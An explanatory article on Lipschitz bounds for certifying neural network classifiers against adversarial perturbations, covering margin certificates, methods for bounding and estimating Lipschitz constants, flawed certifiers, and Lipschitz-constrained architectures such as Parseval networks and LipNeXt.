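# Lipschitz continuity in certified robustness and safe exploration

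## What a Lipschitz bound is and how it certifies a prediction

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a fixed number L such that its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The condition is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), who used it to show when a differential equation has exactly one solution. In machine learning, a valid L and one measurement of the function limit how far its value can differ at any nearby point, without a measurement there. Researchers in certified robustness use this to prove that a small change to an image cannot alter the label a classifier gives it. In safe exploration, a learning system uses it to try new settings, such as those of a robot's controller, without crossing a safety limit.

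The work on classifiers grew out of *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that changes too small to see could make an image classifier give almost any label. The paper called the altered images adversarial examples. Most of the defences that followed did not last. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) cites a review that found many of the defences accepted at a single 2018 conference inadequate soon after their acceptance. Testing a classifier against known attacks cannot rule out new ones, whereas a proof of robustness covers every perturbation up to a stated size.

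### The condition and its cone

The general definition needs only a notion of distance. Let X and Y be metric spaces, that is, sets with a distance d between their points. A function f from X to Y is Lipschitz continuous if some number L satisfies

d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every pair x, x′ in X.

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of f. A Lipschitz bound is any number proved to be at least as large as that constant. The literature often uses "Lipschitz constant" for both, but the difference matters because a guarantee requires a bound, not an estimate that might lie below the constant.

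If a function of one variable has Lipschitz constant L, the lines with slopes L and −L through any point on its graph form a double wedge that opens to the left and right, and the whole graph stays inside it. With more input variables, the two lines become a cone. If L = 2 and f(3) = 5, then f(3.5) lies between 4 and 6, and no input closer than 1 to 3 can raise the output to 7.

A Lipschitz bound limits how steep a function can be, but it doesn't require the function to be differentiable. The absolute value |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, even though it has a corner at zero and no derivative there. The square root √x is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1 but isn't Lipschitz, because its slope grows without limit near zero. Between 0 and 0.0001, it climbs from 0 to 0.01, an average slope of 100. Continuity ensures that the change in output shrinks to zero as the change in input does, but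 it doesn't limit how fast the output can change, so continuity alone can't give a certified radius.

The third function, x², has no single L that works on the whole line, because |x² − y²| = |x + y| · |x − y| and |x + y| can be arbitrarily large. On the interval from −3 to 3, |x + y| is at most 6, so the constant is 6. This is a local Lipschitz constant, which is defined only over a stated region. It also supports a guarantee, as long as the perturbed input stays inside the region, and it can be far smaller than the global constant. But exact local constants are hard to compute for all but small networks.

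A function's gradient at one point is much weaker than a Lipschitz bound because it doesn't limit how much the function changes elsewhere. At x = 0 the gradient of x² is zero, yet two units away the function has risen by 4. Similarly, a classifier can be flat at the image being tested and steep right beside it. For this reason, Tsuzuku and colleagues reject the gradient at a data point as a measure of safety. For a differentiable function with a single output on a convex domain (one without gaps or dents), the Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the gradient's length over the whole domain (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*).

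### The margin certificate

A classifier computes a list of scores F(x), one for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. The Lipschitz condition applies to F rather than to the label. The label jumps at the boundary between two classes, so no classifier with more than one label can be strictly Lipschitz. If the network ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities without changing their order, the calculation can use the scores from before the softmax.

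Let y be the winning class at x. The margin M is the gap between its score and the second highest. Let L be a Lipschitz bound for F, with ℓ2 distance (ordinary Euclidean distance) on both inputs and scores. Then the prediction cannot change under any perturbation δ with

‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is a certified radius. The result is Proposition 1 of Tsuzuku and colleagues, who state it for the correct class, but the argument works for whichever class has the highest score.

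To prove this, let j be any rival class, a the change in the winner's score when x moves to x + δ, and b the change in j's score. The rival can tie or overtake the winner only if b − a ≥ M. Since a and b are two entries in the vector of score changes, a² + b² is at most that vector's squared length, which is at most L²‖δ‖₂². Also, (b − a)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), because the difference between the two sides is (a + b)² ≥ 0. Together these give b − a ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂, which is less than M when ‖δ‖₂ < M/(√2 · L), so the prediction stays the same.

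The √2 comes from the worst case in that proof, where a = −b and the winner's score falls by as much as the rival's rises. The Lipschitz bound limits the length of the vector of score changes. A change of length 1, split evenly between the two scores, moves each by about 0.71 and narrows the gap by √2, or about 1.41.

If a classifier gives an image the scores 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, the margin is 1.5. With L = 1, the certified radius is 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius covers changing any one pixel from black to white. With L = 100, the radius is about 0.011, which covers a change of at most two grey levels out of 255 in a single pixel.

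A large margin can't certify a prediction without a Lipschitz bound. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the margin and L by 100, so the certified radius doesn't change. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plot an example using an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, had a margin of 10.2 on this image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. By the inequality above, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

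For other distances, only the factor changes. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) proves the certificate for every ℓp distance, with 2^(1−1/p) in place of √2 and L measured using that distance for both inputs and scores. Under ℓ1, which adds up the absolute changes, the factor is 1 because the bound limits the sum of the two score changes, and the gap can't shrink by more than that sum. Under ℓ∞, which counts only the largest single change, the factor is 2 because the winner's score can fall by the full amount while the rival's rises by the same amount. The factor is also 2, even under ℓ2, if we only have a separate bound of L on each class's score, because both scores could then change by the full amount at once.

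Certifying a prediction this way takes little computation. L depends only on the network's weights, so one calculation serves for all inputs, and the margin comes from the same forward pass that produces the prediction. Other methods need more. Deciding exactly whether any perturbation of a given size can change a prediction is NP-complete for common networks, which makes it impractical at large scale. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, so it needs many forward passes, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

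### Where L comes from: layers and their product

A neural network applies a series of simpler functions, its layers, and the product of their Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. If f has constant L₁ and g has constant L₂, then applying f and then g stretches any distance by a factor of at most L₁ and then by a factor of at most L₂, so the combined function has a constant of at most L₁ · L₂. Szegedy and colleagues used this rule in 2013 to bound a deep network one layer at a time.

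Most layers consist of a linear step followed by a simple nonlinear one. The linear step sends x to Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights. Subtracting the outputs for two inputs x and x′ cancels b and leaves W(x − x′), so the step's exact Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This factor is called the spectral norm of W, and it equals the largest singular value of W. It can be large even when every weight is small. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose entries are all 0.01 has spectral norm 10. Convolutions, the standard operation in image networks, are also linear, so the same rule applies to them.

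The usual nonlinear step is ReLU, which replaces each negative number by zero and leaves the others alone. Two positive numbers keep their distance, two negative numbers both become zero, and a positive and a negative number move closer together. No coordinate difference grows, so no ℓ2 distance grows, and positive inputs show that the constant is exactly 1. Other choices differ slightly. Luo and colleagues list 1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, and they correct earlier papers that had given the sigmoid a constant of 1. (As a bound, 1 was valid all along. It was merely four times too large.)

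For a plain ReLU network, the product of the layers' spectral norms is a Lipschitz bound. Three layers with norms 2, 3 and 1.5 give L = 9, so the image with margin 1.5 gets a certified radius of about 0.12. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give the two additional rules needed for networks with branches. If two functions have Lipschitz bounds L₁ and L₂, their sum has the bound L₁ + L₂, and concatenating their outputs gives the bound √(L₁² + L₂²).

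Treating the last layer separately can give a larger certified radius. The gap between the scores of classes y and j depends on the final matrix only through the difference of two of its rows, w_y − w_j. If L′ is a Lipschitz bound for everything before that layer, the gap can change by at most L′ · ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ per unit of input change. Dividing each rival class's gap by its own rate and taking the smallest result gives a certified radius without the √2 factor. This radius is never smaller than the one from the plain product, because ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ is at most √2 times the spectral norm of the final matrix.

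Some layers have no Lipschitz constant to multiply. Dot-product self-attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind language models, is not globally Lipschitz. It weights the input by factors that depend on the input, and its steepness grows without limit as the input grows, much like the slope of x². Its Lipschitz bounds hold only within limited regions of the input space.

Even when the product of the layers' bounds exists, it may be far above the network's true Lipschitz constant, which makes the certified radius smaller but still valid. Szegedy and colleagues correctly concluded early on that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that any exist.

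### Stability is not correctness

Researchers score a whole classifier by its certified robust accuracy at a fixed radius ε, which is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and 60 of those 90 have a certified radius of at least 0.5, its ordinary accuracy is 90% and its certified robust accuracy at 0.5 is 60%. The true share of images that are both correctly labeled and stable at that distance may be higher, since some of the other 30 may be stable even though this hasn't been proved.

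The figure is only as reliable as the value of L used to compute it. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary handwritten-digit network and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. An earlier group's published certifier then computed far too small a value for L because of a bug. It reported 98.42% certified robust accuracy at radius 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images it had certified. The same program also certified any input whose scores were all equal, at every radius, even though a tie has zero margin and should not be certified at any radius.

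Even a sound certificate proves only that a prediction is stable. If a classifier labels a cat as a dog by a wide margin, the certificate proves that it will also label every nearby image as a dog. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require access to the true label at prediction time, which no current method has.

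A classifier can be wrong because its prediction is guaranteed not to change. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that altered the class human labellers assigned. The changes stayed within the range where certified classifiers provably kept their answer, so the classifiers mislabelled the altered images. A larger certified radius is an improvement only up to the distance at which the correct class starts to change.

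The certified distance depends on the norm used to measure it, and a certified radius applies only to that norm. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a network for large margins and reached a median certified radius of 1.02 in ℓ2. On images of 784 pixels, this guarantees a radius of only 0.036 in ℓ∞, because changing every pixel by 0.036 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.02. With the same architecture, a competing method designed for ℓ∞ certified a radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples, but this guarantees a radius of only 0.1 in ℓ2. Some changes that people barely notice lie outside both ranges. For example, shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel flips every pixel, which is an ℓ2 distance of 28 on a 784-pixel image.

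## How far bounds and estimates lie from the true constant

The L in a certificate can be the network's true Lipschitz constant, a proved upper bound on it, or an estimate from sampled inputs. For a deep network, the true constant is almost always infeasible to compute. If the upper bound is too high, the certified radius is smaller than it could be. An estimate below the true constant makes the certificate false.

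### Why the product of layer bounds is too high

The product of the layers' spectral norms can far exceed a network's true Lipschitz constant, even when the network has only two inputs. Suppose the first layer multiplies the input by A = diag(3, 1/3) and applies ReLU, and the next layer multiplies the result by B = diag(1/3, 3). Since ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for any c > 0, the scalings cancel and B·ReLU(Ax) = ReLU(x), whose Lipschitz constant is 1. But A and B each have spectral norm 3, so the product bound is 9. Ten of these blocks in a row still compute ReLU(x), while the product bound grows to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. With that bound, an input with a margin of 1.5 gets a certified radius of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 1.06 from the true constant.

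The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. In the example, A stretches the first coordinate and B shrinks it. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, point out that activation functions can do little to align these directions, because they only rescale individual coordinates. If every layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random, a better bound can be smaller by a factor of about π for each activation layer, or about 97 for five linear layers with four activation layers between them. Scaman and Virmaux regard this as the most one can hope for, because the layers of a trained network aren't independent and often stretch several directions strongly.

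In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues published layer bounds for AlexNet, a large image network. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for its five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three layers after them. Each is small, but their product is about 793,000, even without the network's normalization layers. With that product as the bound, a margin of 10 would give a certified radius below 0.00001, far less than one grey level in one pixel. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reported a bound of 2,510 for AlexNet and 9.67 trillion for GoogleNet, a deeper network. The two AlexNet figures come from different trained copies, so the improvement isn't all due to a better calculation. The higher bound for GoogleNet doesn't show that it is more fragile than AlexNet.

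### What a tighter bound costs

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for ReLU networks with only two linear layers. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and for each combination the network acts as a matrix with its own spectral norm. The constant is the largest of these norms over the combinations that some input can produce, and 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The result concerns the worst case and doesn't rule out good upper bounds.

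Scaman and Virmaux's method, SeqLip, bounds neighbouring layers in pairs. For the activation layer between them, it looks for the on-off pattern that stretches a vector most. With up to 20 ReLU units, it can try every pattern (about a million at most). For wider layers it uses gradient ascent, which may stop before it reaches the worst pattern, so the result is not a proved bound. The error was still at most 1% wherever Scaman and Virmaux could compute the exact optimum.

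*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which avoids the search over patterns by using a semidefinite program, a type of optimization over matrices that standard solvers can handle. The slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so if a unit's input changes by Δz and its output by Δy, then Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0. The Lipschitz condition is also a quadratic inequality, L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ 0. The solver finds the smallest L for which each unit can be given a non-negative weight such that the left side of the Lipschitz condition, minus the weighted sum of the units' Δy(Δz − Δy) terms, is never negative. Such weights prove that L is a bound.

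In the two-input example, the first coordinate has Δz = 3Δx and Δf = Δy/3. With L = 1 and a weight of 2/9,

Δx² − Δf² = (Δx − Δf)² + (2/9) · Δy(Δz − Δy).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so |Δf| ≤ |Δx|. A weight of 18 does the same for the second coordinate. LipSDP therefore gives the exact constant, 1, while the product bound is 9.

Computing bounds this accurate becomes slow as networks grow. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies one large matrix constraint as the main bottleneck. It uses the constraint's pattern of zeros to split it into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which speeds up the computation most for deep networks and keeps the same accuracy. The original LipSDP theorem also needed correcting, because it allowed a full matrix of weights and other researchers found counterexamples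 to that version. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes that a diagonal matrix, which has one weight per unit, avoids them.

A newer method, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), bounds the Lipschitz constant within a ball around one input. Layer by layer, it finds which values the units can take while the input stays in the ball, then narrows the range of possible slopes. For example, a ReLU whose input is positive throughout the ball has a slope of exactly 1 there. Narrower ranges can give a smaller bound, but each new input requires a new calculation.

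### Measuring the gap on trained networks

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much certified radius is lost at each step between a certificate and a real attack, using a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They compared four distances: the certified radius, the radius that the true global constant would give, the radius from the local constant around the image, and the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. In theory, each is at least as large as the one before it. The table gives the factor between consecutive distances for an ordinary network and for one trained with its Lipschitz bound in the loss.

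| Gap | Source of the loss | Ordinary network | Trained with its bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radius to global constant | The product bound is too high | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global to local constant | The network is steeper elsewhere than near this image | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local constant to attack | Scores don't change at the steepest rate all the way to the boundary | 1.82 | 1.15 |

For the ordinary network, the three factors multiply to about 82. This is close to the ratio between the medians that Tsuzuku and colleagues report for it, a successful attack at 0.97 and a certified radius of 0.012. Most of the gap comes from the product bound. Even with an exact local constant, the certified radius would be only slightly more than half the size of the attack.

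The constants behind these factors were estimates. For each image, Tsuzuku and colleagues added random noise with a length of about 1, computed the gradient, repeated this 100 times and took the largest gradient as the local constant. The largest local constant across all images served as the global constant. If the network is steeper somewhere they didn't sample, the true global constant is higher and the product bound is less than 39.9 times too large. The overall factor of 82 doesn't depend on these estimates, because it compares a certified radius with the size of a successful attack found by DeepFool, which may have missed a closer adversarial example.

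### CLEVER, an estimate from sampled gradients

For large networks, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed estimating the local constant instead of bounding it. Their score, CLEVER, estimates how far an image must move before a chosen rival class overtakes the predicted one. For ℓ2 distance, the procedure is:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image.
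2. At each point, compute the gradient of the gap between the two classes' scores, and keep the length of the longest gradient.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and read off its upper endpoint.
5. Divide the gap at the original image by this endpoint. The result, capped at 5, is the score.

The reverse Weibull distribution gives the probability that a batch maximum is at most y as

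G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a.

Here a is the largest value that can occur, b sets the spread, and c sets the shape. By extreme value theory, if the maxima of ever larger batches, suitably rescaled, converge to a limiting distribution, it must belong to one of three families. Weng and colleagues use the reverse Weibull because it is the only one with a finite upper endpoint, and the gradient's length can't exceed the local Lipschitz constant. They use a as an estimate of that constant.

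A standard goodness-of-fit test failed to reject the reverse Weibull distribution for at least 93% of images in every setting. But the test covers only the values that the samples reached. If the steepest region fills a millionth of the ball, there is about a 60% chance that all 512,000 samples miss it, and the fitted curve may not reflect it.

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores on photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, with perturbations found by a strong attack, that of Carlini and Wagner. On average, CLEVER behaved like a lower bound. For Inception-v3, one of the three ImageNet networks they tested, the average score was 0.466 when the target class was random, while the attack needed 0.595. A true lower bound can't exceed the size of a successful attack on even one image, but the Inception-v3 score was larger than a successful ℓ2 attack for 25% of images when the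 target was the least likely class, 23% when it was random and 15% when it was the runner-up. For the other two networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the share was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues describe the excess on Inception-v3 as fairly small. It may be acceptable for comparing networks, but not for certifying a prediction.

The geometry of the ball may be part of the problem, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. ImageNet inputs have 150,528 dimensions, according to Weng and colleagues, so a uniform sample from a ball of radius 5 almost certainly lands more than 4.99 from the centre. The attacks succeeded at distances of around 0.6, where samples practically never fall.

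### Goodfellow's staircase and the reply

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) constructs a case in which CLEVER's estimate fails completely. It starts with a fragile network g and rounds each input unit to one of c levels with the staircase function h(x) = ceil(cx)/c, giving a new network g(h(x)). With c = 255, this only reduces the input to ordinary 8-bit precision, so the new network is about as easy to fool as g. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient at a random sample is almost surely zero, and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust, as if it were constant.

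To answer the objection that CLEVER applies only to Lipschitz functions, which can't have jumps, Goodfellow replaced each jump in the staircase with a steep, narrow ramp. The staircase is then Lipschitz with a large constant, but narrowing the ramps can make the chance of any sample landing on one as small as desired. Goodfellow also argued that computers create the same problem by accident, because finite precision makes every non-constant function move in small jumps and rounding can turn a very small gradient into zero. CLEVER does not detect this, and Goodfellow cautioned that its estimate of a bound is not itself a bound.

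Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They say that the score is a tool for network designers, who know about any rounding step and can work around it. The paper's method runs the input through the staircase as usual but treats the staircase as the identity function when computing the gradient, so the samples reflect the steepness of g. It also uses the network's outputs from before the softmax, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients.

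Weng and colleagues tested this on DenseNet, a 121-layer ImageNet network, with two input transformations that hide gradients. For the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with colours reduced from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. The transformations therefore didn't make the network look more robust than it was. They also derived a second score that accounts for how fast the gradient changes. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the second score was higher than the original for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but only 24% when it was random. The second score also depends on a maximum estimated from samples.

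The reply addresses the case where the designer knows about the staircase. It doesn't turn the estimate into a bound, and the failures on Inception-v3 occurred without a staircase.

### When a certifier underestimates L

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) introduced GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. The paper presented GloRo's deterministic guarantee as an advantage over randomized smoothing, which researchers typically run with a false positive rate of about 0.1%. But Tobler and colleagues found that GloRo's reference code issued false certificates on handwritten digits. One weakness was that the code used power iteration to compute spectral norms.

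Power iteration starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, and uses ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ as an estimate of the spectral norm of M. No vector stretches by more than the spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. For M = diag(3, 1), whose norm is 3, a start at (1, 1) gives 2.236, then 2.984, then 2.9998, but a start at (0, 1) gives 1 at every step. The shortfall is usually tiny, but any shortfall means the estimate isn't an upper bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues give an error term that, when added to the estimate, makes it an upper bound with high probability. With 128 random starts, the chance of failure is below one in a trillion.

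Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces M with MᵀM n times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes the 2ⁿ-th root of the result. For diag(3, 1), this gives 3.162, 3.009 and 3.0001 for n = 0, 1 and 2. Stopping early therefore gives a smaller certified radius, but the certificate remains valid.

The failure on handwritten digits had a more specific cause. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 0.000000001 to the vector's length each time it rescaled it. When a layer's weights are very small, the added number can be larger than the length, and the vector shrinks at every step. In a toy network with a first-layer weight of 0.00001, the code calculated that layer's constant as about 0.0000094. Repeatedly halving a layer's weights, as Tobler and colleagues did in the digit network, makes the error far larger.

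Rounding alone can cause the same failure. Tobler and colleagues built a network with two weights, about 10⁻³⁸ and −10⁻³⁸, close in magnitude to the smallest normal number in the usual 32-bit format. GloRo's code rounded its Lipschitz bounds to zero, so it certified every output at every radius, although the prediction changes when the input crosses zero.

Their replacement certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and the program verifier Dafny checked its code against a formal definition of robustness. On a digit network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, almost as many as the 95.76% certified by GloRo's code. Attacks showed that the true share was at most 1.72 percentage points higher than the verified figure. The main drawback was the time needed to compute the Lipschitz bounds, which was 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a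 CIFAR-10 network, although each prediction then took only about 8 milliseconds to certify. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but the network runs in floating point, so the guarantee doesn't cover rounding errors in the scores themselves.

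## Networks trained to have a small known constant

Tighter bounds are slow to compute after training, so many researchers restrict the weights during training to make the product of the layer bounds small and close to the true Lipschitz constant.

### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, applied this idea to image classifiers that matched the best accuracy of the time. They started from the training loss, which measures how badly a network's scores fit the correct labels. Suppose the loss changes by at most λ per unit of change in the scores, and the network has Lipschitz constant Λ. Moving an input by ε then raises its loss by at most λΛε, so on average

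adversarial loss ≤ ordinary loss + λΛε,

where the adversarial loss assumes the worst perturbation of size ε for every input. For the usual log-loss and ℓ2 distance, λ is at most √2. With Λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, an attack can add at most 0.14 to the average loss. With Λ = 1,000 the inequality allows an increase of 141, which is useless as a guarantee.

To keep Λ small, Cisse and colleagues wanted the rows of each weight matrix to be perpendicular and of equal length, so that all its singular values are the same. After each ordinary training step, they applied a correction:

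W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The Parseval update changes each singular value σ of a weight matrix to (1 + β)σ − βσ³. A value of 1 stays the same, smaller values grow, and values slightly above 1 shrink. With β = 0.5, a singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one update and 0.995 after two. But Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, which moves 0.8 only to 0.80009, and each training step can move the singular values away from 1 again. The singular values ended up close to 1 but not exactly 1.

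A residual network adds a block's output to the block's input. If both have a Lipschitz bound of 1, the sum has a bound of 2, and ten such blocks in a row have a bound of 1,024. Parseval networks instead take a weighted average of the two, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, so the bound stays at 1.

Cisse and colleagues tested the networks with a one-step attack, which changes every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they used a signal-to-noise ratio of 40, at which the perturbation is a hundredth as long as the image vector. The Parseval network classified 55.41% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 44.62% for an ordinary network. It was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images. But at a ratio of 33, where the perturbations are larger, its accuracy was 41.19%, compared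 with 51.78% for an ordinary network that had adversarial examples in its training data.

None of these figures is a certified accuracy. The constraint held only approximately, and Cisse and colleagues computed no certified radius. A one-step attack also easily misses adversarial examples that a longer search would find, and this one limited the perturbation in ℓ∞, whereas the constraint was designed for ℓ2.

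### Training for the margin as well

A certified radius depends on both the margin and L. Lipschitz-margin training, developed by Tsuzuku and colleagues, addresses both by adding √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss, where c is the desired certified radius. The correct class then has the highest score only if its original margin exceeds √2·c·L, the condition for a certified radius of c.

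Suppose an image has scores of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, the first class is correct, and L = 1. With c = 0.5, the scores of the wrong classes rise to 3.21 and 1.71, and the correct class still has the highest score. With c = 1.5, they rise to 4.62 and 3.12, so the loss treats the image as misclassified. If c is too large, the best solution is a constant function. Computing L adds about as much computation as one more image in each training batch.

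On Tsuzuku and colleagues' small network, this training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. They also trained a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and attacked it with Carlini and Wagner's method. At an ℓ2 distance of 1.0, it classified 17.69% of images correctly, compared with 0.94% for a Parseval network and 2.02% for a network with ordinary weight decay. The Parseval network's earlier advantage disappeared under this stronger attack. The training lowered clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, from about 98.3% to 96.4%.

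The certificates for this larger network were much weaker than its results under attack, with a median certified radius of about 0.029. A modified version had a median radius above 0.08, roughly equivalent to changing 400 pixel values by one grey level each, but its clean accuracy fell to 86%.

Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute part of the improvement over Parseval networks to their handling of batch normalization, which divides each channel by its standard deviation over the training data and then rescales it. If a constraint halves the weights of the layer before it, the standard deviation also halves, and the division cancels the constraint's effect. Lipschitz-margin training includes the normalization step in L, so normalization can't cancel the penalty in this way.

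### Why orthogonal layers keep the bound tight

Most later designs give every layer a Lipschitz bound of 1, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz and its certified radius is the margin divided by √2. The easiest way to do this is spectral normalization, which divides each matrix by its spectral norm, but the resulting network can be much less steep than the bound allows. For example, dividing diag(3, 1/3) and diag(1/3, 3) by 3 gives two matrices with spectral norm 1, but applying both shrinks every vector to a ninth of its length. The true constant is therefore 1/9, although the product bound is 1, and the margins and certified radii are much smaller than they could be.

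Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a loose bound when the steepest directions of neighbouring layers don't line up. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, which means that it preserves the length of every vector, so no direction is steeper than another. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound of 1 is exact for the linear part of the network, however deep it is.

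Gradient descent doesn't keep a matrix orthogonal, but the matrix exponential can turn any square matrix θ into an orthogonal one. First form A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Then compute

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Transposing this series replaces A with −A, so exp(A)ᵀ = exp(−A), which is the inverse of exp(A), and exp(A)ᵀexp(A) = I. In two dimensions, A has one free number t, and exp(A) is a rotation by the angle t. The optimizer can change θ freely, and the layer stays exactly 1-Lipschitz as long as the program computes the whole series. With t = 0.1, stopping after the A term gives a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of about 1.005, while stopping after the A²/2 term reduces the factor to about 1.00001.

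### LipNeXt and current certified accuracy

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the exponential for the training step rather than for the weights themselves. It starts with an orthogonal weight matrix, converts each gradient step into a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ, and multiplies the weights by exp(Δ), which keeps them orthogonal. Because Δ is small, a few terms of the series are usually enough, so the step takes little computation even for very large networks. The small errors still accumulate, so once per pass through the training data the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

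LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

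The table gives Hu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, with certified robust accuracy at three ℓ2 radii.

| Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

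Without extra data, the larger network was more accurate on clean images but had lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding images from a generative model helped. Further gains may require much more data. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

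On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter version of LipNeXt reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. A separate network, trained for radius 1, reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius, where the best earlier result that Hu and colleagues list was 14.2%. The improvement at 36/255 was much smaller, because the 86-million-parameter BRONet had already reached 40.7% with the help of generated images, which LipNeXt didn't use here.

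These radii are small. A distance of 36/255, or about 0.14, allows a change of 36 grey levels in one colour value of one pixel. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows about two-thirds of a grey level per value. Radius 1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet input, allows about the same change per value. Even so, the network trained for radius 1 lacks a proof of a correct and stable answer on more than three-quarters of the test images.

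### Randomized smoothing is also a Lipschitz bound

Randomized smoothing gets its certificate from a Lipschitz bound too, but the bound comes from added noise rather than from the weights. Let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier assigns a given class to x after the addition of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let Φ⁻¹ convert a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. As Brau and colleagues explain, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier is. If the top two classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

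(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

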